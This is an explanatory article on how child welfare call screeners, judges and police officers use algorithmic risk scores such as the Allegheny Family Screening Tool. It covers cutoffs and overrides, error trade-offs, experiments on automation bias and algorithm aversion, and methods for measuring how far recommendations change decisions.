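# How frontline public officials rely on algorithmic recommendations, and who goes unscored

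## What happens when a frontline worker is shown a risk score?

Public agencies decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, whom to hold in jail before trial and which benefit claims to check, with only partial knowledge of the people involved. The staff who make these decisions (call screeners, caseworkers, judges, benefit officers) have traditionally relied on files, conversations and experience. Many now also see a risk score, which software computes from recorded data to rank people or cases by the predicted chance of a stated outcome. They usually read the score and then decide whether to follow it.

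Child welfare agencies have long used forms on which staff add up risk factors by hand, and *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) groups today's machine-learning tools with these methods. A computer can now calculate a score in moments from hundreds of database fields. The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected child neglect to investigate.

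*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services [DHS], 2024) lists similar child welfare tools in Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties. *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (Allegheny County DHS, 2023) explains how the department also uses administrative data to rank people who need housing help. Courts use risk scores in bail decisions, and some job centres, police forces, immigration authorities and benefit offices have their own systems.

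### One report, from the call to the decision

In an invented but ordinary case, a teacher calls the hotline because two brothers, aged 5 and 9, keep coming to school hungry and dirty. The call may go to the state's hotline or the county's, and staff first decide its legal category. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation to begin within 24 hours if the allegation amounts to abuse or severe neglect, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). County staff must then investigate regardless of the risk score.

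Most reports allege something less severe, usually neglect, and the county can choose whether to investigate them. Such reports made up 85 percent of the referrals studied in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool and still work with the county. A referral is one report, which may cover several children. Staff either "screen in" a referral, sending it for investigation, or "screen it out".

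The teacher's report is one of these. A call screener takes down the details, checks them with the teacher and against official data, and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The screener then looks up all the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation and other services. Finally, the screener runs the tool, which estimates for each child the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates.

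The score is a whole number from 1 to 20 that shows a rank, not a percentage. Each step holds about 5 percent of all child-referrals (one child on one report), so a 20 puts a child in the top twentieth. In tests of the 2019 version, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues found that around 55 percent of referrals with a child at 20 ended in a placement outside the home within two years (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019). The screener sees only the highest score in the family, so if one brother has a 12 and the other a 15, the screen shows 15.

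At this point the screener may still want to know more and can ask for a field screen, a visit to check on the children before anyone decides whether to open a full investigation. A visit is normal practice for some reports, such as those about children aged 3 or younger. The screener then recommends a decision and a supervisor makes it. In practice the two often discuss the evidence and decide together, according to *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, a working paper on an unnamed county whose procedures match Allegheny's.

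If they screen the report in, it goes to an investigator, who has up to 60 days to reach a conclusion. The county doesn't show the score to investigators or caseworkers. This matters for research as well as for families, because researchers test the score against removals. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might look harder for grounds to remove a child, and the score would then partly cause the removal it predicted.

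Allegheny County wanted a score because staff could already look up most of the same records but had little time and no common way of weighing what they found. On an older version of its page about the tool, the county's DHS cites an analysis in which staff had screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. If "highest risk" means highest by the model's own ranking, which seems likely, these figures measure how often staff would have disagreed with the tool, not how often they were wrong.

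### Cutoffs, defaults and overrides

To turn a risk score into a recommendation, somebody has to choose a cutoff, the score at which the suggested action changes. Allegheny County has two, each combined with a condition about the children's ages. Under the rules that Allegheny County DHS described in April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 triggers the "high-risk protocol" if at least one child in the household is under 16, and a score of 1 to 12 triggers the "low-risk protocol" if every child is 7 or older.

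Each protocol includes an explicit recommendation of what to do and a default decision that takes effect unless a staff member changes it. The default is to investigate high-risk referrals and not to investigate low-risk ones. Supervisors can override the default, and the department reports that they do so regularly. A departure is any decision that differs from the recommendation, and an override is a departure that the system records as one.

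If the brothers' highest score is 19, the screener sees a high-risk protocol label but no number. The county then investigates unless the supervisor overrides the default and, under the procedure that Vaithianathan and colleagues set out in 2019, justifies the decision in writing. If the highest score is 9, the low-risk protocol still doesn't apply, because one of the boys is 5. The screener sees the 9 on a coloured bar with no recommendation, and the decision whether to investigate is left open.

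That room for choice is called discretion, and staff have more of it in some cases than in others. When the screen shows only a score of 9, they can decide as they think best without explaining why. They can still do so under the high-risk protocol, but one of the two choices takes extra work. The low-risk protocol probably restricts them less, since a screener can investigate a low-risk referral without a supervisor's approval, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

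In 2019 the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of referrals and the low-risk protocol covered 4 percent. The high-risk protocol applies to three of the twenty scores, which should cover only 15 percent of children, but its share of referrals is larger because one high-scoring child is enough to trigger it. For the other 72 percent of referrals, workers saw a score but no recommendation. Some agencies show scores and never make a recommendation. In the county that hosted the field experiment in *Better Together?* (2025), the screen gives a score for each child, highlights the highest, and shows how often children at each score end up in foster care.

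As far as published documents show, the 2024 rules still hold. Rittenhouse and colleagues, in an article published in July 2026, use the same two score bands and call them the most recent. They date the present low-risk rule to October 2019; before that, it required a lower score and children of about 12 or older. They give the high-risk age limit as "16 or under", while the county gives it as "younger than 16", an inconsistency that goes back to the 2019 documents. Because their data stop in 2019, they could have missed a change in the last two years. The county's current page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as in use but gives no cutoffs.

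The county has described its rules imprecisely. The older page describes a "mandatory screen in" for the highest scores and says staff must investigate these cases, but supervisors could overrule it, and did. When a government algorithm is said to make a decision "mandatory" or "advisory", it helps to ask what happens if the official does nothing, and what the official must do to get the other result.

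### How a score can be wrong

Any cutoff produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a case above the cutoff in which the predicted outcome doesn't happen, and a false negative is a case below the cutoff in which it does.

Imagine ten referrals. A judge will later remove a child in three of them, which have scores of 19, 15 and 8. The other seven have scores of 18, 14, 11, 9, 6, 4 and 2. Here is how three different cutoffs would divide them.

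| Cutoff | Referrals flagged | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and above | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 13 and above | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 and above | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row, and only the cutoff changes. Moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The county can't choose a cutoff from data alone, because the choice depends on how bad it is to investigate a family for nothing compared with leaving a child in danger. The American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats design choices like this one as possible policy decisions.

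The usual measure of a score's accuracy, the AUC ("area under the curve"), does not depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with a tie counting as half. The example has 3 × 7 = 21 possible pairs. The true case with a score of 19 scored higher than all seven non-cases, the one with 15 scored higher than six, and the one with 8 scored higher than three. The true case therefore has the higher score in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUC of 76 percent. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

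The real tool does about as well. Vaithianathan and colleagues report an AUC of 76 percent for the 2019 version, with 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for other children. They concede that the first version's figures of 77 to 78 percent were too high, because some children in the test data had siblings in the training data.

In the same tests that produced the 76 percent figure, the high-risk rule flagged 23.8 percent of referrals, or 238 in every 1,000. About 113 of those 238 (47.6 percent) led to a placement within two years, and the other 125 did not. About 98 more placements came from the 762 referrals that the rule did not flag. A flagged family was therefore slightly more likely than not to keep its children, and the rule flagged only 53.7 percent of the referrals that led to a placement. It still did far better than picking families at random, since only about 21 percent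 of all these referrals led to a placement.

Because judges and caseworkers decide on removals, a model that predicts removal may be predicting how the system treats a family rather than harm to the child. To test this, the developers linked the scores to hospital records. Compared with other children, those on high-risk referrals had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury, and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an injury from abuse. As a check, the developers also looked at cancer visits, which the score should not predict, and found no clear link overall. For children who weren't Black, however, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high, a statistically significant result that makes the check less reassuring than the developers' summary of it.

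People also make false positive and false negative errors, and the error rates depend heavily on the definitions. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a false negative when staff screen out a referral and the child enters foster care within six months. Before staff had the tool, this happened in 1.5 percent of referrals involving White children and 3 percent of those involving Black children. If a false positive is an investigation with no foster care placement within six months, the rates were 37 and 43 percent, respectively. If it is an investigation that substantiates no allegation, they were 22 and 25 percent. Even these lower rates may overstate how many investigations were needless, because some families get useful help from an investigation that leads to neither a placement nor a substantiated allegation.

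### What the worker knows and the database doesn't

The 2019 model used 126 variables, which the developers' method selected from 451 candidates. They include the number of recent referrals about the child, the months a parent spent in the county jail over the past year, whether the mother smoked before the pregnancy, whether Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the birth, and whether the call came in the morning. The model also uses the type of allegation, which the first version left out, but it does not use race.

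In principle, the screener can look up everything that goes into the score. As De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) point out in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the screener also has information from the call itself. The teacher might mention that the boys' mother started night shifts two weeks ago and that their grandmother is about to move in, or that the younger boy is afraid to go home. The model would get the same entry either way, a tick under something like "inadequate physical care". Private information is anything about a case that is available to the human decision-maker but not to the algorithm.

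The usual argument for keeping a person in charge is that the software can quickly sum up a long record and the worker can add what the record lacks, so the two together should do better than either alone. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found caseworkers making much the same point in transcripts of their discussions. They explained their disagreements with the score by saying that it relied heavily on history and lacked context.

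The argument is a good one, but it depends on two conditions. First, the extra information has to help predict the outcome beyond what the record already shows. This is plausible, since a child's fear probably does provide information that a count of past referrals doesn't capture. Second, the worker has to give that information roughly the right weight, which is more doubtful. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool, screeners almost never learned what became of the families they had screened in or out. Without that feedback, it is hard to see how anyone could find out which details of a call matter. A vivid detail that predicts nothing can make a decision worse as easily as an informative one can improve it.

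According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, however, the county meant the score to help most when the call gives little information or is inconclusive, that is, when the worker has little private information to add. Which information is private to the worker can also change. The type of allegation stopped being private once the developers added it to the model.

Some of the information that staff have and the score leaves out is about the office rather than the family, such as how many reports have come in that day. A supervisor who screens out a high-scoring referral in a busy week may be using that information, but it doesn't make the child any safer.

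The database also has gaps, which matter because a score depends on existing records. In the 2019 version, a variable was set to zero whenever its data were missing, although many groups of variables also had a separate marker for missing data. A family that moved to Pittsburgh last month and a family that has lived there for ten years without trouble can both have zero past referrals and zero months in the county jail. The zeros describe the long-term residents' history, but they may only mean that the county has no records of the newcomers' lives before the move.

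## What is automation bias, and do public officials show it in experiments?

Psychologists use the term automation bias for giving an automated aid more weight than the evidence warrants, either by acting on its errors or by overlooking problems it fails to flag. For example, a newcomer's low score may only reflect missing records. A screener who realises this can discount the score, but one who relies on it may screen out a report even though the caller described something serious.

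An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt. For example, the software might label a case high-risk because it has confused the mother with another woman who spent months in jail. The screener opens an investigation even though both dates of birth are on the screen. An error of omission is missing something because the aid gave no warning. A screener who sees a low score, for example, might pay less attention when the caller mentions that the younger boy is afraid to go home.

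Real cases are rarely this clear, because what later happens to one family can't show whether the screener gave that family's score too much weight. Aviation researchers had an easier task because they could build a simulator in which the right answer was always on the display.

### Errors in a simulated cockpit

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a basic flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge went into the red.

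Half of the students also had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
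| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

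Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated these error rates as a warning about cockpit design, but left out the last row of the table, which shows that students with the aid did better overall. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, and students used it well on those. Automation bias can therefore exist even when an aid improves decisions on average. An agency that looked only at the errors people made by following its software would miss the errors the software prevented.

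Skitka counted one of the six events as missed only if the student pressed nothing at all, whereas the other 88 events required the correct response. This probably helps explain why students without the aid missed only 3 percent of the six events but got about 18 percent of the 88 wrong, although they had no prompts for any of them. The same scoring rule applied to students with and without the aid, so it can't explain the large difference between the two groups.

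Professional pilots made similar errors. When an alert system falsely reported an engine fire during simulated flights, nearly all of them shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of a fire, and the pilots later said that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose one.

Skitka tested 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs, and found no significant difference between the two groups in either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions didn't significantly help, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 out of 6, compared with 3.84 after the normal training), but they missed just as many unannounced events.

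The experiment is a reason to doubt that having a screener and a supervisor decide together is in itself a safeguard. But the comparison is loose, because the "co-pilots" had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they watched the display, whereas a supervisor may be able to concentrate on the case.

### Why people stop checking

Checking takes effort and usually turns up no mistakes. The aid in the first experiment gave 88 correct instructions and 6 wrong ones, so a student who checked them all would have confirmed almost 15 correct instructions for every mistake they caught. Attention could easily drift. Some people stop looking at the gauges, but others may look and believe the aid over the gauges, or look without taking in what the gauges show.

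People may also learn to trust an aid because it is usually right. The evidence from the students is mixed. On average they thought the aid's instructions were correct about 82 percent of the time, when the real figure was 94 percent, so most of them clearly weren't following it out of a belief that it was infallible. But students who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44.

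Another explanation is that people feel less responsible when they share a task. Psychologists have found that individuals often work less hard in a group than alone, and Skitka and colleagues suggested that people may treat a computer as another member of the team. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and of commission (0.66). They reported this after the flights, so some may have been explaining what they had already done.

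Aviation Today adds that people may treat the computer as an authority, or doubt themselves. A pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume the computer has detected something they missed.

Unlike the students, public officials may follow a recommendation to avoid writing a justification or taking the blame. If a supervisor in Allegheny County agrees with a high-risk recommendation only for that reason, this looks like automation bias, but the supervisor may not believe the score at all. Training people to be more sceptical of the software would do little to change this behaviour.

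### When people give algorithms too little weight

Other researchers have worried about the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. The best-known evidence is from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who in 2015 asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another participant's. People were less forgiving of the algorithm's mistakes than of a human's. After seeing it make mistakes, they became less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than a single person.

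Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often mistakenly cite this work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. Participants in this work who had not seen the algorithm's performance either preferred it or had no clear preference. Logg and her co-authors ran their own experiments to see how people treat an algorithm's advice before they know how well it has done.

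They measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice they receive:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. Someone who guessed 143 pounds and then 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds between their first guess and the advice, so their weight of advice is 45 percent. The measure runs from 0 percent for ignoring the advice to 100 percent for adopting it completely.

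The average was 45 percent when the experimenters said the advice came from an algorithm, but only 30 percent when they said the same advice came from other people. The difference was similar when people predicted the popularity of songs (37 and 21 percent) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (38 and 26 percent). Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected aversion.

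People prefer their own judgement to other people's, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. When participants could base a bonus payment on either an algorithm's estimate or another participant's, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own estimate. An official deciding whether to follow a risk score is usually choosing between the algorithm and their own judgement.

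The same person can show both appreciation and aversion, because the two terms involve different comparisons. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice was the average of 314 people's estimates, and participants would have done best to adopt it outright. They moved their own estimates only 34 percent of the way towards it, compared with 24 percent towards advice from one other person. They preferred the algorithm to a human adviser but still gave it much less weight than they should have.

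The participants most like public officials were 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors. They and 301 members of the public did the same photograph task and made three forecasts, including whether Britain would start the formal process of leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether or not it came from an algorithm. When it did, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

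This suggests that experience can make officials harder to persuade, but the evidence comes from only three forecasts. The advice on one of them was also badly wrong. It gave a 12 percent chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage, and this did happen, so anyone who ignored the advice had a good chance of making a better forecast.

The weight of advice is hard to use outside experiments. A hotline screener doesn't write down an estimate before seeing the score, and afterward decides whether to investigate rather than giving a number. Without a first estimate, nobody can tell how much the score changed the screener's judgment.

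### Do people try less hard with a better aid?

If people stop checking because an aid is usually right, a more accurate aid could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* shows how this could happen with a simple model of a recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good enough. The recruiter can accept the aid's advice or investigate, which always reveals the right answer but takes effort. If a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of investigating subtracts 0.2, the recruiter should investigate only when the chance of being wrong would otherwise be more than 20 percent.

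Suppose the aid leaves the recruiter 70 percent sure that a candidate is good. The 30 percent chance of error is high enough that the recruiter investigates and gets the right answer. A better aid might make the recruiter 85 percent sure. The chance of error is then 15 percent, which is too low to justify investigating, so the recruiter accepts the advice. The recruiter's accuracy on such candidates falls from 100 to 85 percent, even though the aid has improved.

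The model depends on the assumption that effort leads to the right answer. That may be roughly true for a pilot checking a gauge, but it's much less true for a screener assessing a neglect report, who can spend an hour on the phone and still not know what will happen to the child.

Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications each. Dell'Acqua knew the applicants' ability from an international survey of adult skills. Some recruiters had no aid, and the others had one that was about 75 percent, about 85 percent or more than 99 percent accurate. They knew which kind they had and got feedback on 12 practice applications before the 32 that counted.

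Each approximate result below is the average for recruiters who had no aid plus the group's estimated difference from that average. The results exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.

| Accuracy of the aid | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 72% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 |

The worse aid clearly made recruiters spend longer on each application, but it is doubtful that it also led to better decisions than the 85 percent aid. The difference in correct decisions could easily have been due to chance (a p-value of about 0.5). On a second measure, which accounted for how confident the recruiters were, those with the worse aid did better, but only at the edge of statistical significance (p-values of 0.05 and 0.06).

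Dell'Acqua concludes that people with the better aid were "falling asleep at the wheel", but the table fits at least as well with the reading that their main problem was departing from good advice too often. Recruiters with the 85 percent aid spent about as long on each application as those with no aid, so the aid doesn't seem to have reduced their effort much, if at all. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right about 85 percent of the time instead of 74 percent. Even recruiters who knew their aid was almost always right followed it only about 85 percent of the time.

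The experiment is still a useful warning about testing software on its own. The recruiters' decisions were not detectably better with an 85 percent accurate aid than with a 75 percent accurate one, though an agency making that switch might expect a ten-point improvement.

### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and a more selective kind of reliance in three survey experiments in the Netherlands. They recruited 605 citizens for the first, 904 for the second and 1,345 civil servants for the third.

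Participants read an invented case about teachers. It included a prediction of how well the teachers would perform and a warning signal, which was other evidence that contradicted the prediction. For example, a teacher with a low predicted performance might have good results on other assessments. Some participants read that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts. If people defer more to computers than to human experts, more participants should follow the prediction despite the warning when it comes from an algorithm.

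Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between the two groups in any of the experiments, and so no evidence of automation bias. Their test was narrower than Skitka's cockpit test, which compared people who had an aid with people who had none, because the Dutch experiments compared two sources of the same advice. If 60 percent of each group had followed the advice against the evidence, the experiments would have shown no automation bias, even though most participants had accepted bad advice.

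The result therefore counts against the idea that people are more likely to follow advice because it is called an "algorithm", but it doesn't show whether they follow algorithms more than they should.

The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, which is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the teachers' ethnic backgrounds. The 904 citizens were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when it was about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was similar for advice from the algorithm and from human experts, so the bias was in how people used the advice. Even a fair score could lead to unequal treatment if staff accepted its warnings about one group but questioned its warnings about another.

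The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made the civil servants more aware of discrimination. The third experiment took place shortly after the scandal, so this is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out several other explanations.

The participants' occupation changed along with the date. Civil servants may be less prone to selective adherence than other citizens regardless of the year, perhaps because their training stresses equal treatment. They may also have been quicker to guess what the researchers were looking for. After a national scandal about discrimination, officials would have an obvious reason to give answers that looked fair, and might still act differently at work.

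Chance could also partly explain the pattern among citizens. The third experiment was larger than the second, so it is unlikely to have missed an equally strong effect by chance, but it could have missed a weaker one. Repeating the experiment with Dutch citizens after the scandal, or with civil servants in a country that had no such scandal, would help show whether the date or the occupation mattered.

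Researchers can also deliberately make participants more careful. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a follow-up study in which they made a randomly chosen share of participants accountable in advance for their decisions. If awareness of scrutiny explains the civil servants' behaviour, selective adherence should be weaker in that group. Their summary describes the design but includes no results.

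### Police officers and advice they already agree with

In a similar test, Dutch police officers used a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system, which recommends police action based on past data. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *‘Just like I thought’* that the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. When a recommendation went against their judgement, they generally kept to their own view, according to the ALGOPOL research project's summary, *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023).

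Trusting a system more when it agrees with you is far from blind obedience, and it isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer and a system are each right 70 percent of the time about a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely and their errors unrelated. When they agree, they have a 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 percent, chance of being right. When they disagree, each has a 50 percent chance. The officer therefore has good reason to trust the system more when it agrees, and loses no accuracy by ignoring it when it disagrees.

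If the system is right 80 percent of the time, however, it will be right in about 63 percent of disagreements. An officer who always ignores it then makes avoidable mistakes, and makes more of them the better the system is. The officer's decisions will still match most of its recommendations, so the agreement rate could be high even though the system never changes a decision.

Selten and colleagues argue that officers who rely on their own judgement can correct a faulty recommendation, but will also resist a fair system that could have corrected their prejudice. This resistance is close to selective adherence, although matching an officer's professional judgement is different from matching an ethnic stereotype. An officer's intuition may include both stereotypes and real knowledge of the area, and it would be hard to separate the two by looking only at the officer's choice.

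A common proposal is to have the software explain its recommendations so that people can judge when to rely on them. In the Dutch experiment, explanations did not affect the officers' trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a more recent experiment that compared written, visual and combined explanations among retired police officers and members of the public. The combined explanations increased the retired officers' stated trust in a predictive policing system but did not improve their decisions. No kind of explanation led people to match their trust to the system's performance.

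### What an invented case leaves out

A vignette is a short invented case that people respond to in a survey. Researchers can give two groups the same case with one detail changed, and be fairly confident that this detail caused any difference in the answers. They can rarely do this in a working office, where cases with high scores also differ from those with low scores in many other ways. However, a vignette leaves out much of what might cause automation bias.

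The most important omission may be repeated use. People can learn to trust a reliable aid, or get bored with checking it, only if they use it many times. Students in the cockpit experiment dealt with 100 events, and a screener may see thousands of scores. Someone who reads about an algorithm for the first time and makes one decision has had no chance to become complacent. They also haven't seen the algorithm make mistakes, which put people off in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues.

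A vignette also tends to show participants the warning signal, so they have to decide how much it matters but don't have to find it. A call screener might need to open another database or ask the caller one more question to find it, and could easily skip that step when the queue is long and the score is low. These studies can therefore provide some information about whether people discount contrary evidence once they have it, but very little about errors of omission.

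Survey answers also lack the consequences of real decisions. Nobody loses a job or a child because of them, and no supervisor asks about them the next morning. It's hard to predict how this affects the results, since fear of blame could make an official check the software's recommendation more carefully or simply follow it. The pilots in the simulator also give reason for caution about taking people's answers at face value. They shut down an engine because of a single fire alert, then indicated on paper that one alert was not enough.

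## How can departures from a recommendation be counted?

To find out whether staff rely on its software, an agency often starts with the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff overrule. A low rate alone doesn't show heavy reliance, because staff can follow a recommendation either because it changed their minds or because they would have made the same decision anyway.

Imagine three offices with 1,000 cases each, and suppose somebody knows what the staff would have decided without seeing the recommendation.

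| Office | Departures without seeing it | Departures after seeing it | Net shift | Share of would-be disagreements that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 (30%) | 240 (24%) | 6 points | 20% |
| B | 60 (6%) | 50 (5%) | 1 point | 17% |
| C | 300 (30%) | 50 (5%) | 25 points | 83% |

Offices B and C both report an override rate of 5 percent and have an agreement rate of 95 percent, so neither rate distinguishes them. They differ in baseline agreement, which is how often staff would make the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. It is 94 percent in B (940 cases) and 70 percent in C (700 cases). The software therefore changed very little in B, but in C it changed most of the decisions that would otherwise have departed from the recommendation.

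The net shift is the departure rate without the recommendation minus the departure rate with it. Dividing the net shift by the departure rate without the recommendation gives the share of would-be disagreements that turned into agreement. For Office C, that is 25 ÷ 30, or 83 percent. Office A has almost five times as many overrides as Office B, yet the recommendation turned a slightly larger share of A's would-be disagreements into agreement.

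The shift is "net" because some staff may react against a recommendation. If they did so in 20 of A's cases, staff must have moved towards the recommendation in 80 others, since 300 − 80 + 20 = 240. The true share would then be 27 percent (80 of 300), so the 20 percent in the table is a minimum.

### Finding the baseline

Researchers can't observe the same official deciding the same case both with and without a recommendation, so they have to compare groups of cases that are as similar as possible. Random assignment is the most reliable way to form these groups.

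Office A's figures are close to real ones from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court. The Public Safety Assessment scores each person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how court employees calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The researchers could therefore see how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had not seen.

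*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares how often a judge departed from a recommendation when it was hidden and when it was visible. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 284 of 943 cases (30.1 percent) when it was hidden and in 232 of 948 (24.5 percent) when it was visible. Showing the recommendation therefore reduced departures by a net 5.6 percentage points, or roughly 19 percent of the would-be disagreements. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

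Imai and colleagues nevertheless found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Both results can be right, because the judge became stricter where the recommendation was strict and more lenient where it was lenient. These changes cancelled out in the totals, with the judge choosing a signature bond in 705 cases without the printout and 705 with it.

Random display can mismeasure the effect of a recommendation too. A judge who sees the printout in every second case may learn what it tends to recommend and apply this to the other cases, which would make the measured shift too small. The Dane County printout also listed the person's age and criminal history, so some of the shift may come from having those facts on one page rather than from the recommendation.

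If an agency has already given the software to all its staff, researchers can compare decisions from before and after it arrived. To find the baseline agreement, or how often earlier decisions matched what the software would have recommended, they also have to score the old cases using the records as they stood at the time. The 27 percent of highest-risk cases that Allegheny County staff used to screen out is probably a baseline of this kind.

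A before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else, such as a law or the mix of cases, changed at about the same time. Comparing the days just before and after a sudden introduction reduces this risk. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, did this in a large Texas county that adopted risk assessment overnight. Release without a money bond rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. The result can therefore depend on how long researchers keep counting. *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands* compares more than ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, introduced a sentencing tool called COMPAS. Comparing whole periods provides more cases, but also makes it more likely that other changes affected the results.

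Introducing the software in some offices before others helps separate its effect from those other changes. Suppose one office gets the software in January and its departure rate falls from 30 to 20 percent, while the rate in an office still waiting for it falls from 30 to 27 percent over the same months. The software probably accounts for about 7 of the 10 points. This estimate holds only if the two offices would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful if the most enthusiastic managers volunteered to go first.

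Technical faults can also help. If scores vanish from the screen for a week and the agency can calculate them later, that week's decisions show how often staff agree with the scores without seeing them. But after years of using the tool, staff may remember what sort of case gets a high score, so their unaided decisions may differ from those they made before it was introduced. If a fault displays wrong scores instead, researchers can calculate the correct scores afterwards and check whether decisions followed the displayed scores or the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses this test in Allegheny County.

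A cutoff allows a comparison even when the software works perfectly and everyone uses it. Cases just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so a sudden jump in decisions there probably comes from the recommendation. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. Suppose a system recommends an investigation above a cutoff, and staff investigate 60 percent of reports just below it and 72 percent of reports just above it. Just above the cutoff, staff depart from the recommendation in 28 percent of cases, but would have disagreed with it in about 40 percent if they hadn't seen it. The recommendation therefore produces a net shift of 12 percentage points, or 30 percent of the disagreements expected without it.

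That result applies only to cases near the cutoff, and staff may respond differently to the very highest scores. If staff see a score on both sides of the cutoff, the jump also does not measure any influence of the score itself. Other rules may also start at the cutoff, such as Allegheny County's requirement to justify overrides in writing, and these could cause part of the jump.

### When the right answer is known

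In a laboratory, researchers can ask for an answer, show the advice and then ask again. This shows when individuals change their minds, which comparisons between groups of cases can't show. The usual measure for numerical estimates is the weight of advice. For choices, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which a person switches to the advised answer.

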